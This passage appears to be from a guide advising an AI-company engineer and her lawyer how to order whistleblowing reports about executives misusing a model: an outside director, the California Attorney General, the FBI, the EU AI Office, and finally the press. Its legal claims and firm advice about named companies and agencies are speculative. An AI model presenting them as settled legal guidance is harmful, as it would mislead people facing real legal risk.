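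On Tuesday the lawyer calls one outside director. Before giving any details, the lawyer asks whether the director would have outside experts copy some records without telling management. If the director hesitates or wants to check with the general counsel, the lawyer ends the call and goes to the Attorney General that afternoon. If the director agrees, the lawyer tells him where the copy is and which records to preserve, and asks him to finish by noon on Wednesday.

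If the engineer works at Anthropic, she might prefer to approach a trustee of the Long-Term Benefit Trust rather than a director. California law should protect what she tells a director, who probably counts as someone with authority over her, but a trustee may not count because the trust doesn't manage the company. Her lawyer should therefore report to the Attorney General first, even if only an hour before calling a trustee.

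On Wednesday the lawyer goes to the authorities, whatever the director has done. A cooperative board can secure the records and suspend accounts, but it can't prosecute blackmail, and it may later prefer to settle quietly. The lawyer should approach the Attorney General's deputies first, because they can ask for a search warrant or a restraining order. The lawyer can also tell the FBI, and can tell the AI Office if the company plans to release the model in Europe.

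Reporting to several authorities at once reduces the risk that all of them ignore the engineer, but they shouldn't all act at once. If EU regulators sent the company questions on Thursday, the executives might delete the records that California's investigators planned to seize on Friday. The engineer's lawyer should ask one office to lead and the others to wait until it has the evidence. The lawyer should give the engineer's name only to the office that needs her sworn statement.

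### When to go to a reporter

The engineer and her lawyer should agree in advance on a deadline, perhaps two weeks after the first report, for an authority to secure the records or explain why it won't. If none has done so by then, the lawyer can try another authority and ask the first one whether publicity would damage an investigation. If that fails too, the engineer can turn to a reporter.

A news story does the most damage while the records still exist and nobody has copied them, because the executives can destroy them. It does less damage if the evidence is clearly gone, and the least if the evidence is safe. In every case the employee takes a legal risk, because California doesn't clearly protect what she tells a newspaper.

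### Facts that would change the order

The sequence assumes that the executives don't suspect anything, that nobody is in immediate danger and that the engineer can find an independent director. If the facts are different, she should do something else:

- **Someone is in physical danger, or is copying the weights now.** She should call the police or the company's security staff before looking for a lawyer.
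- **The founder controls the board.** At Meta or xAI, her lawyer should skip the directors and go to the Attorney General.
- **The executives already know.** Her lawyer should contact the director, the Attorney General and the SEC within the same hour.
- **The official on the folder works for the Attorney General.** The FBI should hear first.
- **The misuse may serve someone in the White House.** The Attorney General should lead, and her lawyer should give federal agencies as little identifying detail as possible.
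- **An outside supplier holds its own copy of the records.** Deletion matters less, and she can afford to ask inside first.
- **Her complaint is about a skipped safety test, not executives' private use of a model.** The internal channel is a sensible place to start if the person who runs it wasn't involved.

### Objections to this sequence

A cautious lawyer might leave out the director, who may be a friend of the chief executive. Even if the director is discreet, an assistant might see an entry in his calendar. These are good reasons to leave him out if the deputies are ready to ask for a warrant. But they may not be, and a director can have his company's records copied without a judge's permission. If the lawyer can speak to the deputies first and they want to move at once, the call to the director should wait.

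The board should hear the accused executive as soon as the records have been copied, and before it dismisses him or says anything in public. WilmerHale criticised OpenAI's old board for not letting Altman respond. An executive could still object that investigators would hear the accusation before he could answer it. But copying the records first also protects him if he is innocent, since an approval dated before the warning could clear him, and nobody could claim he wrote it afterwards.

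Leaving the press until last may also be too slow. If the authorities take as long as they did in past cases, the executives could finish a month-long scheme before the engineer gets a reply. The agreed date limits how long she waits, though two weeks is a guess. The wait should be shorter if she learns that the executives are about to approach the senator, and longer if investigators tell her that they are preparing a search.
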